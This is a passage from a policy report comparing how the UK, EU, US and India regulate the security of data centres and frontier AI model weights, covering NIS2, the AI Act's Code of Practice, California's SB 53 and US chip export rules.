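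That is a reasonable argument against regulating every company that owns a server, but it does not justify which data centres the thresholds cover, since a hospital's records are more essential than most of what a 1 MW commercial data centre holds. The committee's point about resources may matter more in practice. Ofcom will be new to this work, and a 1 MW threshold gives it many more sites to supervise than Singapore's 10 MW threshold would.

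### When the duties would begin

MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November 2026 and rejected at least one, Lords Amendment 108, by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Business Quarter reports that the Lords will consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December. Once both Houses agree on the text, the Bill can receive Royal Assent, which makes it law.

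After Royal Assent, ministers will still have to bring the data centre duties into force through secondary legislation, and they plan to consult on technical thresholds and introduce the duties in phases, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026). The government has not set a date for the data centre duties. Once they take effect, operators will have three months to register, so Ofcom is unlikely to have a complete list of the larger sites until well into 2027 at the earliest.

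## The European Union's rules for data centres and for advanced AI models

The European Union protects AI infrastructure through two sets of rules. The NIS2 Directive, its main cybersecurity law, imposes duties on companies that sell data centre space or cloud computing. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to secure the models themselves, including their weights. Neither Singapore's licence nor the British Bill has an equivalent requirement for developers to secure their models. When a developer rents its cluster from another company, NIS2 applies to that company and the AI Act applies to the developer.

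### Which data centres and clouds NIS2 covers

The EU adopted the NIS2 directive in December 2022. It works mainly through laws that each member state has to pass. Cloud and data centre companies are generally covered if they have at least 50 staff, or if their turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Coverage depends on the company's overall size rather than on megawatts, so a large company's 0.5 MW server hall is covered, but a 5 MW hall owned by a very small firm may not be.

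NIS2 also covers smaller companies if a disruption to their service could significantly affect public health or safety. A landlord with a 0.8 MW data centre that serves several hospitals would fall below the British thresholds but would probably have duties under NIS2.

As in Singapore, the rules for data centre services exclude sites that a company owns and runs only for itself. A developer could train a model in its own 100 MW building without becoming a data centre provider. This exclusion may matter less once the developer sells access to the finished model, because NIS2 treats software as a service as a form of cloud computing. Cloud providers must protect the systems they use "for their operations" as well as those that serve customers, and the systems used for operations could well include the training cluster.

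### What the companies have to do

Companies must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against all kinds of physical and digital hazards. These measures must include backups, disaster recovery, supply-chain security, encryption policies and control of staff access. Management must approve and oversee the measures, and authorities can hold management liable for failures.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) adds detail for cloud and data centre companies. Its introduction lists fire, flood, power failure, explosions, sabotage and civil unrest among the threats, and suggests separate fire compartments, emergency power and backup air conditioning.

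Many of the detailed requirements apply only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible". A company that considers one of these unsuitable can leave it out but must document why. This spares small operators some unnecessary work, but two similar sites could both comply with quite different defences.

Most large cloud and data centre companies are "essential" entities, and most medium-sized ones are "important" entities. The two categories differ mainly in how closely the authorities supervise companies and what the authorities can do about a breach.

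| | Essential entities | Important entities |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Inspections, audits and random checks at any time | Action after evidence of a possible breach |
| Fines that national law must allow | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | At least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Last resort | Temporary ban on a chief executive acting as a manager | No such ban |

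A 2% fine would be €2 billion for a cloud company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion, while an Indian operator that neglects a protected system risks a penalty of roughly $1,000.

### When a company must report an incident

A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification. If the incident is still ongoing by then, the company must send a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

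The implementing regulation defines which incidents are significant. A cloud provider must report a complete outage of more than 30 minutes. A data centre provider must report any complete outage, reduced service lasting more than an hour, or a breach of physical access to the site. Both must report an incident that could cost them more than €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower. A failed chiller or a drone strike that stopped the service would therefore have to be reported, which India's CERT-In Directions do not require.

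The reporting period also starts later in the EU than in India. CERT-In requires companies to report suspected incidents within six hours. Under the EU regulation, a company is "aware" only when an initial assessment has given it reasonable certainty that a significant incident has occurred. If an engineer spots a strange login at 5 am, and the company needs until 11 am to establish that an intruder got in and copied files, the report would be due at 11 am the same day in India and at 11 am the next day in the EU.

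The rules are not well suited to stolen model weights. The theft of a company's own trade secrets is a significant incident for that company. If a cloud provider loses a customer's weights, the incident would have to qualify on other grounds, such as a suspected malicious action that compromises data "related to the provision" of the provider's service. A customer's stored files probably meet that description, and the compensation owed to the customer could easily exceed €500,000.

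The developer might still not hear about the theft quickly, because providers have to tell customers about an incident only if it is likely to disrupt the service. NIS2 also requires providers, where applicable, to tell customers how to respond to a significant cyber threat, which could help if the stolen passwords still worked.

### The critical entities directive and its exemption

On the same day as NIS2, the EU adopted a companion directive on the resilience of critical entities. It requires operators of essential services to consider fences, barriers, perimeter monitoring and background checks on staff. Its annex lists cloud and data centre providers, but Article 8 exempts them from these duties (EUR-Lex) because the EU considered that NIS2 already imposed at least equivalent duties.

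Member states still had to identify critical companies in the sector by 17 July 2026. Identified companies are essential entities under NIS2, whatever their size. They are also included in the national risk assessment, which must consider terrorism and hybrid threats, and are eligible for state support such as training and, in some cases, money. Governments may impose stricter national duties.

The two directives differ on staff vetting. The critical entities directive lets operators ask the state for background checks, which can draw on criminal records from other EU countries, but this procedure is in a chapter that does not apply to data centres. Under the NIS2 regulation, companies are expected to check staff backgrounds, but they are not given the same means of obtaining official records. An AI developer worried about foreign spies would therefore lack the state's help with vetting unless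 national law provided it.

### How far member states have put NIS2 into law

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass their NIS2 laws, and most missed the deadline. The Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 in November 2024 and sent a further warning to 19 in May 2025. In July 2026 it referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice, according to The News International's *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules* (2026). Most countries appear to have acted by now, given the falling numbers, but others besides these four may still be behind.

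Ireland still had not fully transposed the NIS2 directive in late August (Kitson, *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay*, 2026). It could face a penalty of €2.8 million plus daily fines (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026).

Ireland's delay can affect sites in other EU countries. Under NIS2, a cloud or data centre company answers mainly to the country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, and several large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. If one of them made those decisions in Dublin, Irish authorities would be responsible for supervising its data centre in Madrid. The implementing regulation applies directly in every EU country, but a regulator needs national law to inspect sites and impose fines.

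### The compute threshold in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates model developers wherever their servers are. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

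This threshold can cover developers that a capacity threshold would miss. A cluster of 4,096 Nvidia H100s, the number that Sarvam received, would take about ten weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% of its rated speed. The cluster would need only about 5 MW, half the capacity at which Singapore requires a data centre to have a security licence.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but only if officials notice them.

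The Act also covers foreign developers that put their models on the EU market. If an Indian company offered a model above the threshold to European customers, it would have to protect the model's weights on its cluster in Mumbai. No general Indian law seems to require this. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act does not define "adequate".

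### The Code of Practice and its attackers

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Under that chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, developers will often need to adopt at least "the state of the art" (European Commission, 2025).

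Each developer that signs must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. The appropriate measures depend on this goal, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI.

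An earlier draft of the Code was more specific. A template for developers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, apparently follows that draft and calls for at least SL3 on RAND's security scale, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The final Code describes similar attackers but does not mention RAND's scale. Developers can therefore decide for themselves whether to expect attacks by a foreign intelligence service, although the Commission may disagree.

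The measures themselves are far more specific about model weights than any of the Indian, Singaporean or British rules.

| Aim | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Keep intruders off the network | Multi-factor login, email filtering, prompt software updates |
| Protect unreleased weights | A register of every copy, strong encryption, restricted access to data centres and regular inspections |
| Make copying harder | Few people with direct access, security reviews of software that can read the weights, limits on how fast data can leave |
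| Guard against insiders and tampering | Background checks, isolation of the model from other systems, checks for tampering with training data |
| Test the defences | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, bug bounties, constant monitoring |

A one-terabyte weights file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a fast connection. If the system limited outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, stealing the file would take more than nine days, and the security team would have a much better chance of noticing.

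A developer can replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aims, and can introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. METR (2025) revised its template after the final Code appeared, and the template still includes encrypted weights and limits on unmonitored internal access.

The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and it ends when the developer publishes the model's own weights. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. But more models will become exempt as open models improve. A commercially valuable model might then have no protection under the Code, although Article 55 itself contains no such exemption.

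### Who signed, and what the others must show

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the Code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Companies that have not signed the Code still have to comply with Article 55. They must show the Commission, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, that they have protected their models adequately by other means. The Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information than signatories.

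The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can demand information, get access to a model, order a recall, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

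The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before these powers began. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. Those duties are separate from Article 55, and the law does not appear to have delayed enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

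### A rented cluster

Suppose a developer trains a model above the compute threshold on a cloud provider's cluster, in a data centre that the provider rents from a third company. All three companies are large. An intruder then uses a stolen password to copy the model's weights.

| Company | Main duty | What it reports about the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | NIS2, for the building, power and cooling | Nothing, unless the intruder also breached its site or systems |
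| Cloud provider | NIS2, for the cluster and its cloud service | An early warning to the national authorities within 24 hours |
| Developer | Article 55, for the model and its physical infrastructure | Under the Code, a first report to the Commission's AI Office within five days |

Article 55 makes the developer responsible for the security of hardware that it neither owns nor controls. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the Code expects physical infrastructure to be protected against theft and unauthorised access throughout a model's life. The developer can inspect the landlord's building or vet the cloud provider's engineers only if its contract with the cloud provider gives it those rights, and the provider may in turn need to obtain them from the landlord.

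A small developer might have to switch cloud providers to get such terms, because the AI Act does not require a provider to help developers meet the Code. NIS2 does at least require the provider to secure its own service.

It is less clear whether the provider counts as a cloud provider under NIS2 if it reserves the whole cluster for one developer for several years. NIS2 describes cloud computing as access to a "scalable and elastic pool" of resources that several users can share. A single-tenant cluster does not fit that description well, though the directive also includes private clouds. The provider could argue that it is only leasing equipment, and a regulator would have to decide.

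If the model were just below the compute threshold, the two suppliers would still have the same duties, but the developer would normally have none under Article 55. The law would then protect the weights only as it protects any other file on a cloud provider's system.

### Complaints about overlap and vague standards

Data centre companies objected to the NIS2 implementing regulation while it was still a draft. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) asked the Commission to align the measures with the international security standard ISO 27001 and to publish a tool for comparing the two. It also wanted operators to report only severe breaches of their customer agreements, and colocation sites to be exempt from reporting breaches of physical access.

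The industry got part of what it wanted. According to the final regulation, its requirements draw on ISO 27001 and other standards, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, later published guidance that maps the requirements to such standards. But the Commission kept the trigger for physical access. That was probably right, because a stranger in a server hall could remove a drive or plant a device without interrupting service.

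The overlap in incident reporting is harder to remove. An intrusion that exposes a model's weights and users' conversations could require reports under NIS2, the AI Act and data protection law. NIS2 prevents regulators from fining a company under both NIS2 and data protection law for the same conduct, but it does not merge the reports. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including NIS2, in a Digital Omnibus bill separate from the AI amendment. The entry point would not cover a developer's reports to the AI Office. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2025) shows, in marked-up text, that the bill would also change the critical entities directive.

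The vagueness of "adequate" protection may be useful, because a fixed list of security measures would soon become outdated, while a standard tied to the state of the art should rise as defences improve. But a developer cannot know whether it has done enough until the Commission examines it. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by saying which attackers it expects developers of the most capable models to withstand.

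### The two pending proposals

In January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which created the EU's system of security certificates. The new law would allow restrictions on technology from suppliers the EU considers high-risk, and an accompanying proposal would simplify parts of NIS2. The supplier rules, much like the powers that British ministers want, could affect which network switches and power equipment AI clusters use.

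The planned Cloud and AI Development Act aims instead to increase the EU's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, and it was still going through the legislative process on 18 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Several European organisations support it, but critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

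Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, welcomes the proposal but wants it to avoid duplicating other EU laws. It also objects to limiting faster permits to special "acceleration zones", which it thinks would favour large, centralised sites. This objection is partly commercial, since telecoms companies want to build smaller sites of their own. But the Gulf strikes also give it some force on security grounds, because one attack could more easily disable several data centres if they were concentrated in a few zones.

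The proposal's main security provisions concern cloud services that public bodies buy. It would create four assurance levels for these services, based on the risks of relying on foreign providers. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that the proposal treats sovereignty as an information security issue and is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European alternatives grow. A private developer training a model for commercial customers would not have to use a cloud service at any of the four levels.

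## United States rules on model theft and on AI chips sent abroad

A company that opens a data centre in the United States has no general federal security duty like the one NIS2 imposes in Europe. American rules on AI infrastructure mostly apply because of other things the company does, such as training a very large model, selling to the government or exporting chips. The chip rules matter most to India because they continue to apply after the chips leave the United States.

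### Sixteen sectors and an unfinished reporting rule

No federal law appears to set security duties specifically for data centres. The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and places data centres mainly in information technology, along with software and hardware companies. Being in a sector brings advice from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) but few duties, much like the status Britain gave its data centres in 2024.

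Incident reporting will be the main exception. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, requires critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). These duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency has repeatedly missed its own target dates for publishing it. CISA had planned to publish the rule in May 2026 (Inside Privacy, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*), and then in September. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), where it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate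 Waits*, 2026).

CISA's 2024 draft rule would have covered any company in a critical sector that was too big to count as a small business, and some smaller ones. If the final rule keeps that size test, a large colocation operator would have to report cyber incidents regardless of who its tenants are. Because the Act covers cyber incidents, the operator would have to report a failed chiller only if a hacker caused the failure.

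### What California and New York ask developers to publish

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, directly addresses model weights. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The compute threshold is ten times the European one. The 4,096 chips that Sarvam received would take nearly two years to reach it.

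Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish the framework, makes materially false statements about it or does not follow it.

This is a duty to disclose a practice, not to meet a standard. Suppose one developer writes that two people must approve every copy of its weights, and another writes that it uses "industry-standard access controls". Both have probably complied, although the first is much better protected. If an engineer at the first company copies the weights without approval, the company has broken its framework and could be fined. The second company might allow the same thing without breaking its own framework. The law therefore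 gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The European duty to provide "adequate" protection is also vague, but a regulator there can decide that a developer's defences are too weak, even if the developer has described them honestly.

Disclosure still has some value because customers, journalists and competitors can compare the frameworks, and a developer that promises noticeably less than its rivals may have to explain why. SB 53 is less useful for finding out about thefts. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly for years without triggering a report.

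The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 came closer to setting a standard, as it called for "reasonable" protections against unauthorised access to frontier models, including by sophisticated attackers. Before signing it in December 2025, the governor agreed amendments with legislators that made it much more like California's law. The amended version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

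### Federal contracts, federal land and bills in Congress

Federal agencies can demand more from companies that sell to them. To sell to an agency, a cloud provider generally needs approval under FedRAMP, a programme that checks cloud services against a long catalogue of security controls. Its top level, FedRAMP High, is for systems whose failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The defence department has its own certification scheme for contractors, which it began writing into new contracts in November 2025.

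Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the defence department to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys and to apply them through its contracts. The standards must cover risks such as model theft and poisoned training data. They could become the most demanding American standards for model weights, but they would bind only the department's suppliers.

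The government has been less consistent about data centres on federal land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres, with security standards that explicitly covered model weights. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with one aimed mainly at faster permits. An action plan published the same day called for new technical standards for high-security data centres, but these were for military and intelligence use.

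The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to people who use American chips over the internet. Neither bill would set minimum defences for private data centres.

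### The security conditions written for chip exports

The most detailed American security rules for AI data centres were written for sites abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can require a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a particular country or customer. BIS vets some customers in advance as "validated end users", and suppliers can then ship to them without a new licence each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened this scheme to data centres in October 2024.

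The approval letter lists what the data centre may receive and on what conditions. The conditions could include new physical and digital security measures, or blocking access for people who work for certain foreign organisations, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS also said it might seek assurances from the host government and agreement to on-site reviews. Participation is voluntary. Under BIS's earlier text of the scheme, a refusal created no new licence requirement, and the company could still apply for ordinary licences.

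In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much larger rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and created an export control on the weights of some advanced closed models. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set out what the rule would have required of validated data centres. In the table, "embargoed countries" means Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.

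| Area | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Building | No windows in the server core, and either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response |
| Computer systems | Controls consistent with FedRAMP High, which an accredited outside assessor must confirm every year |
| Model weights | Storage on devices that no other organisation uses, with limits on how fast data can leave |
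| Staff | Vetting before unescorted entry, and no one who has worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an embargoed country |
| Suppliers | No dependence on advanced chips or network equipment from companies based in embargoed countries |
| Chips | A count for each site twice a year, protection against tampering, and procedures to prevent seizure |

The conditions on weights require the operator to work out how fast each interface needs to send data and to cap it at that speed. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator may offer access only through a narrow, well-defined connection, such as one for querying the model. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months would take a speed of about half a megabit per second, a twentieth of the speed in the European example.

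The conditions also address outages more fully than India's rules for protected systems do. FedRAMP High requires emergency power and an alternative processing site, and the guidelines rate the availability of advanced weights as highly as their secrecy.

Some of the other conditions had little to do with a site's security. A validated company could keep the weights of a controlled model in Mumbai only if the facility's owner or operator came from a short list of close allies. India was not on the list, so an Indian company's data centre would have failed the test however secure it was. Indian companies could become validated themselves only if the Indian government had an arrangement with the US government.

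Staff vetting might have been awkward too, because anyone who had worked for a company based in an embargoed country needed extra checks, and Chinese phone makers have employed many engineers in India. An operator listed in India would also have had to report every Chinese shareholding, because the exemption for small stakes applied only to companies traded mainly on the allies' stock exchanges.

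### What replaced the Diffusion Rule

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it, but the replacement took 18 months, and the rule stayed in the published regulations until then. BIS sent one version of the replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

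That ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule's regulations. The new interim rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

The export category for model weights no longer exists, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The guidelines for validated data centres were still in the published regulations in August, but much of their section on weights depended on that category. The November rule also amends the part of the regulations that contained the guidelines, so the guidelines probably no longer apply in their old form. The basic October 2024 scheme predates the Diffusion Rule and may well survive.

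The new rule mainly concerns who uses the chips. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. BIS (2026) said the change brought the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

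### How the November rule reaches an Indian site

India is not on the list of countries to which every shipment of advanced chips needs a licence. The rule restores earlier licence requirements for China and various other countries, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. An Indian company that buys chips for Indian customers therefore normally needs no licence, so BIS cannot use licence conditions to set requirements for guards, passwords or staff.

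However, the rule on remote access applies everywhere. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them, which draw roughly 1 MW. The limit covers all such customers together, and linked data centres count as one.

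| What an Indian operator does | Position under the November rule |
|---|---|
| Buys 4,000 H100s for Indian customers | Normally no licence |
| Rents 500 of them to a Chinese company, its only such customer | Below the limit |
| Rents 1,000 to the Indian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed |
| Sells 1,000 to another Indian data centre, knowing that it will rent them to a Chinese company | Licence needed, although the chips never leave India |

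The third case could easily catch an operator by surprise because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the control also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has, even if their current holder took no part in the original export. Data centres already above the limit on 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

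An Indian operator therefore needs to know who ultimately owns its customers. CERT-In already requires it to record a customer's legal form and key managers, but those details may not reveal a parent company in China. Knowing the owner is becoming more important because Indian officials want suppliers in the IndiaAI scheme to sell spare GPU time to customers worldwide.

These checks improve security only slightly. An operator that looks into who owns its customers might turn away a hostile state's front company, but it could comply fully and still leave a domestic customer's model weights unencrypted.

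The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting other senior officials. If India were added, a company such as Yotta would need a licence for each purchase of advanced chips, and BIS could make good security a condition of the licence. Companies with an American parent would be exempt as long as the exporter met reporting requirements. Amazon could then expand in Mumbai while its Indian competitors waited for approval.

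### If Washington set India's strictest terms

No general Indian law specifies how a private developer must store its model weights, so an American licence with conditions like those of January 2025 would probably impose the strictest security rules at any commercial AI site in India. It would also be easy to enforce. India's penalty for neglecting a protected system is trivial, but an operator that broke its agreement with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could lose access to the next generation of chips, which might end its business.

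India would have little control over how long the terms lasted. BIS published the 2025 guidelines in January, said in May that it would not enforce the underlying rule, and rescinded that rule the following year. An operator that had started building a windowless server hall in February 2025 would still have a more secure building, but the approval it hoped for might no longer be available.

The terms would also reflect American worries. The staff rules excluded people who had worked for the Chinese or Russian intelligence services but did not name Pakistan's, because Pakistan is not under an American arms embargo. An Indian agency writing the same rule would almost certainly have included it. India might also want to protect some models from American intelligence, which would be hard under a licence that opens the site and its records to American auditors.

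Under the guidelines, BIS in Washington would also have received the chip counts, had access to the yearly assessments and heard about chips stolen in transit. The guidelines did not require the operator to tell CERT-In or NCIIPC any of this. India could have asked for copies when negotiating the arrangement its companies needed, but getting them would have depended on how much the United States wanted the deal.

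The condition on seizure does not distinguish between theft and seizure under a court order. If Indian police had come with a lawful order to take servers as evidence, the operator would have had to obey, and might then have had to explain to BIS why its procedures had failed to prevent the seizure.

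## Should India write separate security rules for AI infrastructure?

A hypothetical Indian company owns a 100 MW campus near Chennai, including the buildings, power equipment and chips. A foreign AI developer rents 90 MW of the computing capacity to train a model. The other 10 MW runs a model that an Indian bank uses to check payments for fraud. The campus takes its power from the grid, has no subsidised customers and contains no protected system.

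A 90 MW supply could power about 72,000 Nvidia H100s, at roughly 10 kW for every eight chips. A model trained on that cluster would pass the EU's compute threshold in about four days and California's in about six weeks, so it would count as advanced under both laws.

### One campus under eight sets of rules

The first three rows of each table below show Indian rules that could apply to the campus. The other rows show what would apply if the same campus, with the same customers, were in the jurisdiction named. The British duties are in a Bill that is not yet law.

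| Rules | What triggers the duties | Who has the duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, protected systems | A gazette notice naming the computers | The organisation with the protected system | NCIIPC |
| India, CERT-In Directions | No designation or size test | The operator and the bank, and probably the developer | CERT-In |
| India, banking rules | The bank's use of the site | The bank, and the operator only through its contract | Reserve Bank of India |
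| Singapore | 10 MW and outside customers | The operator | IMDA |
| United Kingdom | 1 MW and outside customers | The operator | Ofcom, plus the Information Commission for cloud services |
| EU, NIS2 | The operator's size as a company | The operator | A national authority |
| EU, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The developer | European Commission |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | The developer | The state's attorney general |

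| Rules | Physical security and outages | Model weights | First incident report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, protected systems | No standard for fences, power or fire | Protected if the notice covers them | "Timely" | 100,000 rupees (roughly $1,000), plus compensation |
| India, CERT-In Directions | None | No storage rules, but theft is reportable | Six hours | 10 million rupees (roughly $100,000), a year in prison, or both |
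| India, banking rules | Whatever the bank negotiates | Whatever the bank negotiates for its own model | Set by the contract | Damages for breach of contract |
| Singapore | Yes | Only the general duty to secure the service | Not yet set | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Mainly through the cloud provider's duties | 24 hours | Fines, including daily ones |
| EU, NIS2 | Yes | Only the general duty to secure the systems | 24 hours | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
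| EU, AI Act | Yes, for the model's infrastructure | Yes | Five days, under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California | None | The developer must publish its practices and follow them | Usually 15 days, but only for thefts that cause death or injury | $1 million per violation |

Foreign law could also apply to the Chennai campus. If the developer sells the finished model in Europe, the EU's AI Act also applies to the developer's work in Chennai. The strictest rule on model weights at an Indian site would then be a European one, enforced by officials in Brussels. How American export controls apply depends on who owns the developer. If its parent company were Chinese, a supplier would need an American licence to provide the chips, because the cluster is more than 90 times the limit for such customers.

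Australia decides which data centres to regulate based on their customers. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers commercial data storage and processing for governments. It also covers these services for operators of other critical infrastructure, such as large banks, if their business-critical data is involved. The company that runs the service must register it, manage physical, staff, supply-chain and natural hazards as well as hacking, and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. The bank's 10 MW would probably bring part of the campus under this Act. The training cluster might stay outside, because the Act covers only assets that serve such customers "wholly or primarily", and a foreign AI developer is not one of them.

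### What the Indian rules leave out

If the chillers at the campus fail in hot weather, the bank's fraud checks stop. No Indian rule in the tables sets minimum requirements for cooling, generator fuel or fire barriers, but the Singaporean, British and NIS2 rules would require the operator to manage these risks.

Insurance may partly fill this gap. The insurance broker Aon warns that modern data centres link their control systems, monitoring tools and outside vendors, so a cyber incident could damage equipment and cause a long interruption, according to IANS's *India's data centre boom raises power, cyber and infrastructure risks* (2026). Aon also says insurers increasingly assess a site from design through daily operation. An insurer that would have to pay for fire damage has good reason to ask about fire barriers, but much less reason to worry about a foreign intelligence service copying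 a customer's model weights.

The second gap is that the Indian rules cover reporting a theft but not how to store model weights or who may copy them.

The operator also has no direct duty to the bank's regulator, although the bank depends on the operator. Under the British Bill, a regulator could name such a company a "critical supplier" and impose duties on it. NIS2 covers most cloud companies automatically. In India, the bank has to negotiate for the same protection.

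Designating the campus might not change the operator's behaviour, because a $1,000 penalty for neglecting it is tiny compared with the cost of building it. *Building India's Data Centres* (Sen 2025), a Takshashila Institution report, puts the average cost of building a data centre in India at $7 per watt, or about $700 million for a campus of this size.

### Would the government's proposals fill the gaps?

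The Ministry of Electronics & Information Technology (MeitY) made the clearest promise of a security duty six years ago, in a draft for discussion. *Data Centre Policy 2020* (2020) said MeitY would "publish and mandate minimum standards" for data centres, including security standards. It did not say what the standards would contain or what would happen to an operator that ignored them.

The draft also proposed making data centres an essential service under the Essential Services Maintenance Act, 1968. That Act mainly lets the government ban strikes, so the proposal was less like the British plan than it sounds. It might have kept engineers at work during a crisis, but it would not have required physical safeguards such as fire doors. The government later gave data centres the infrastructure status that the draft had proposed, but it never implemented the policy as a whole, according to Telecomlive's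 *MeitY jumpstarts talks on data centre policy to boost capacity*.

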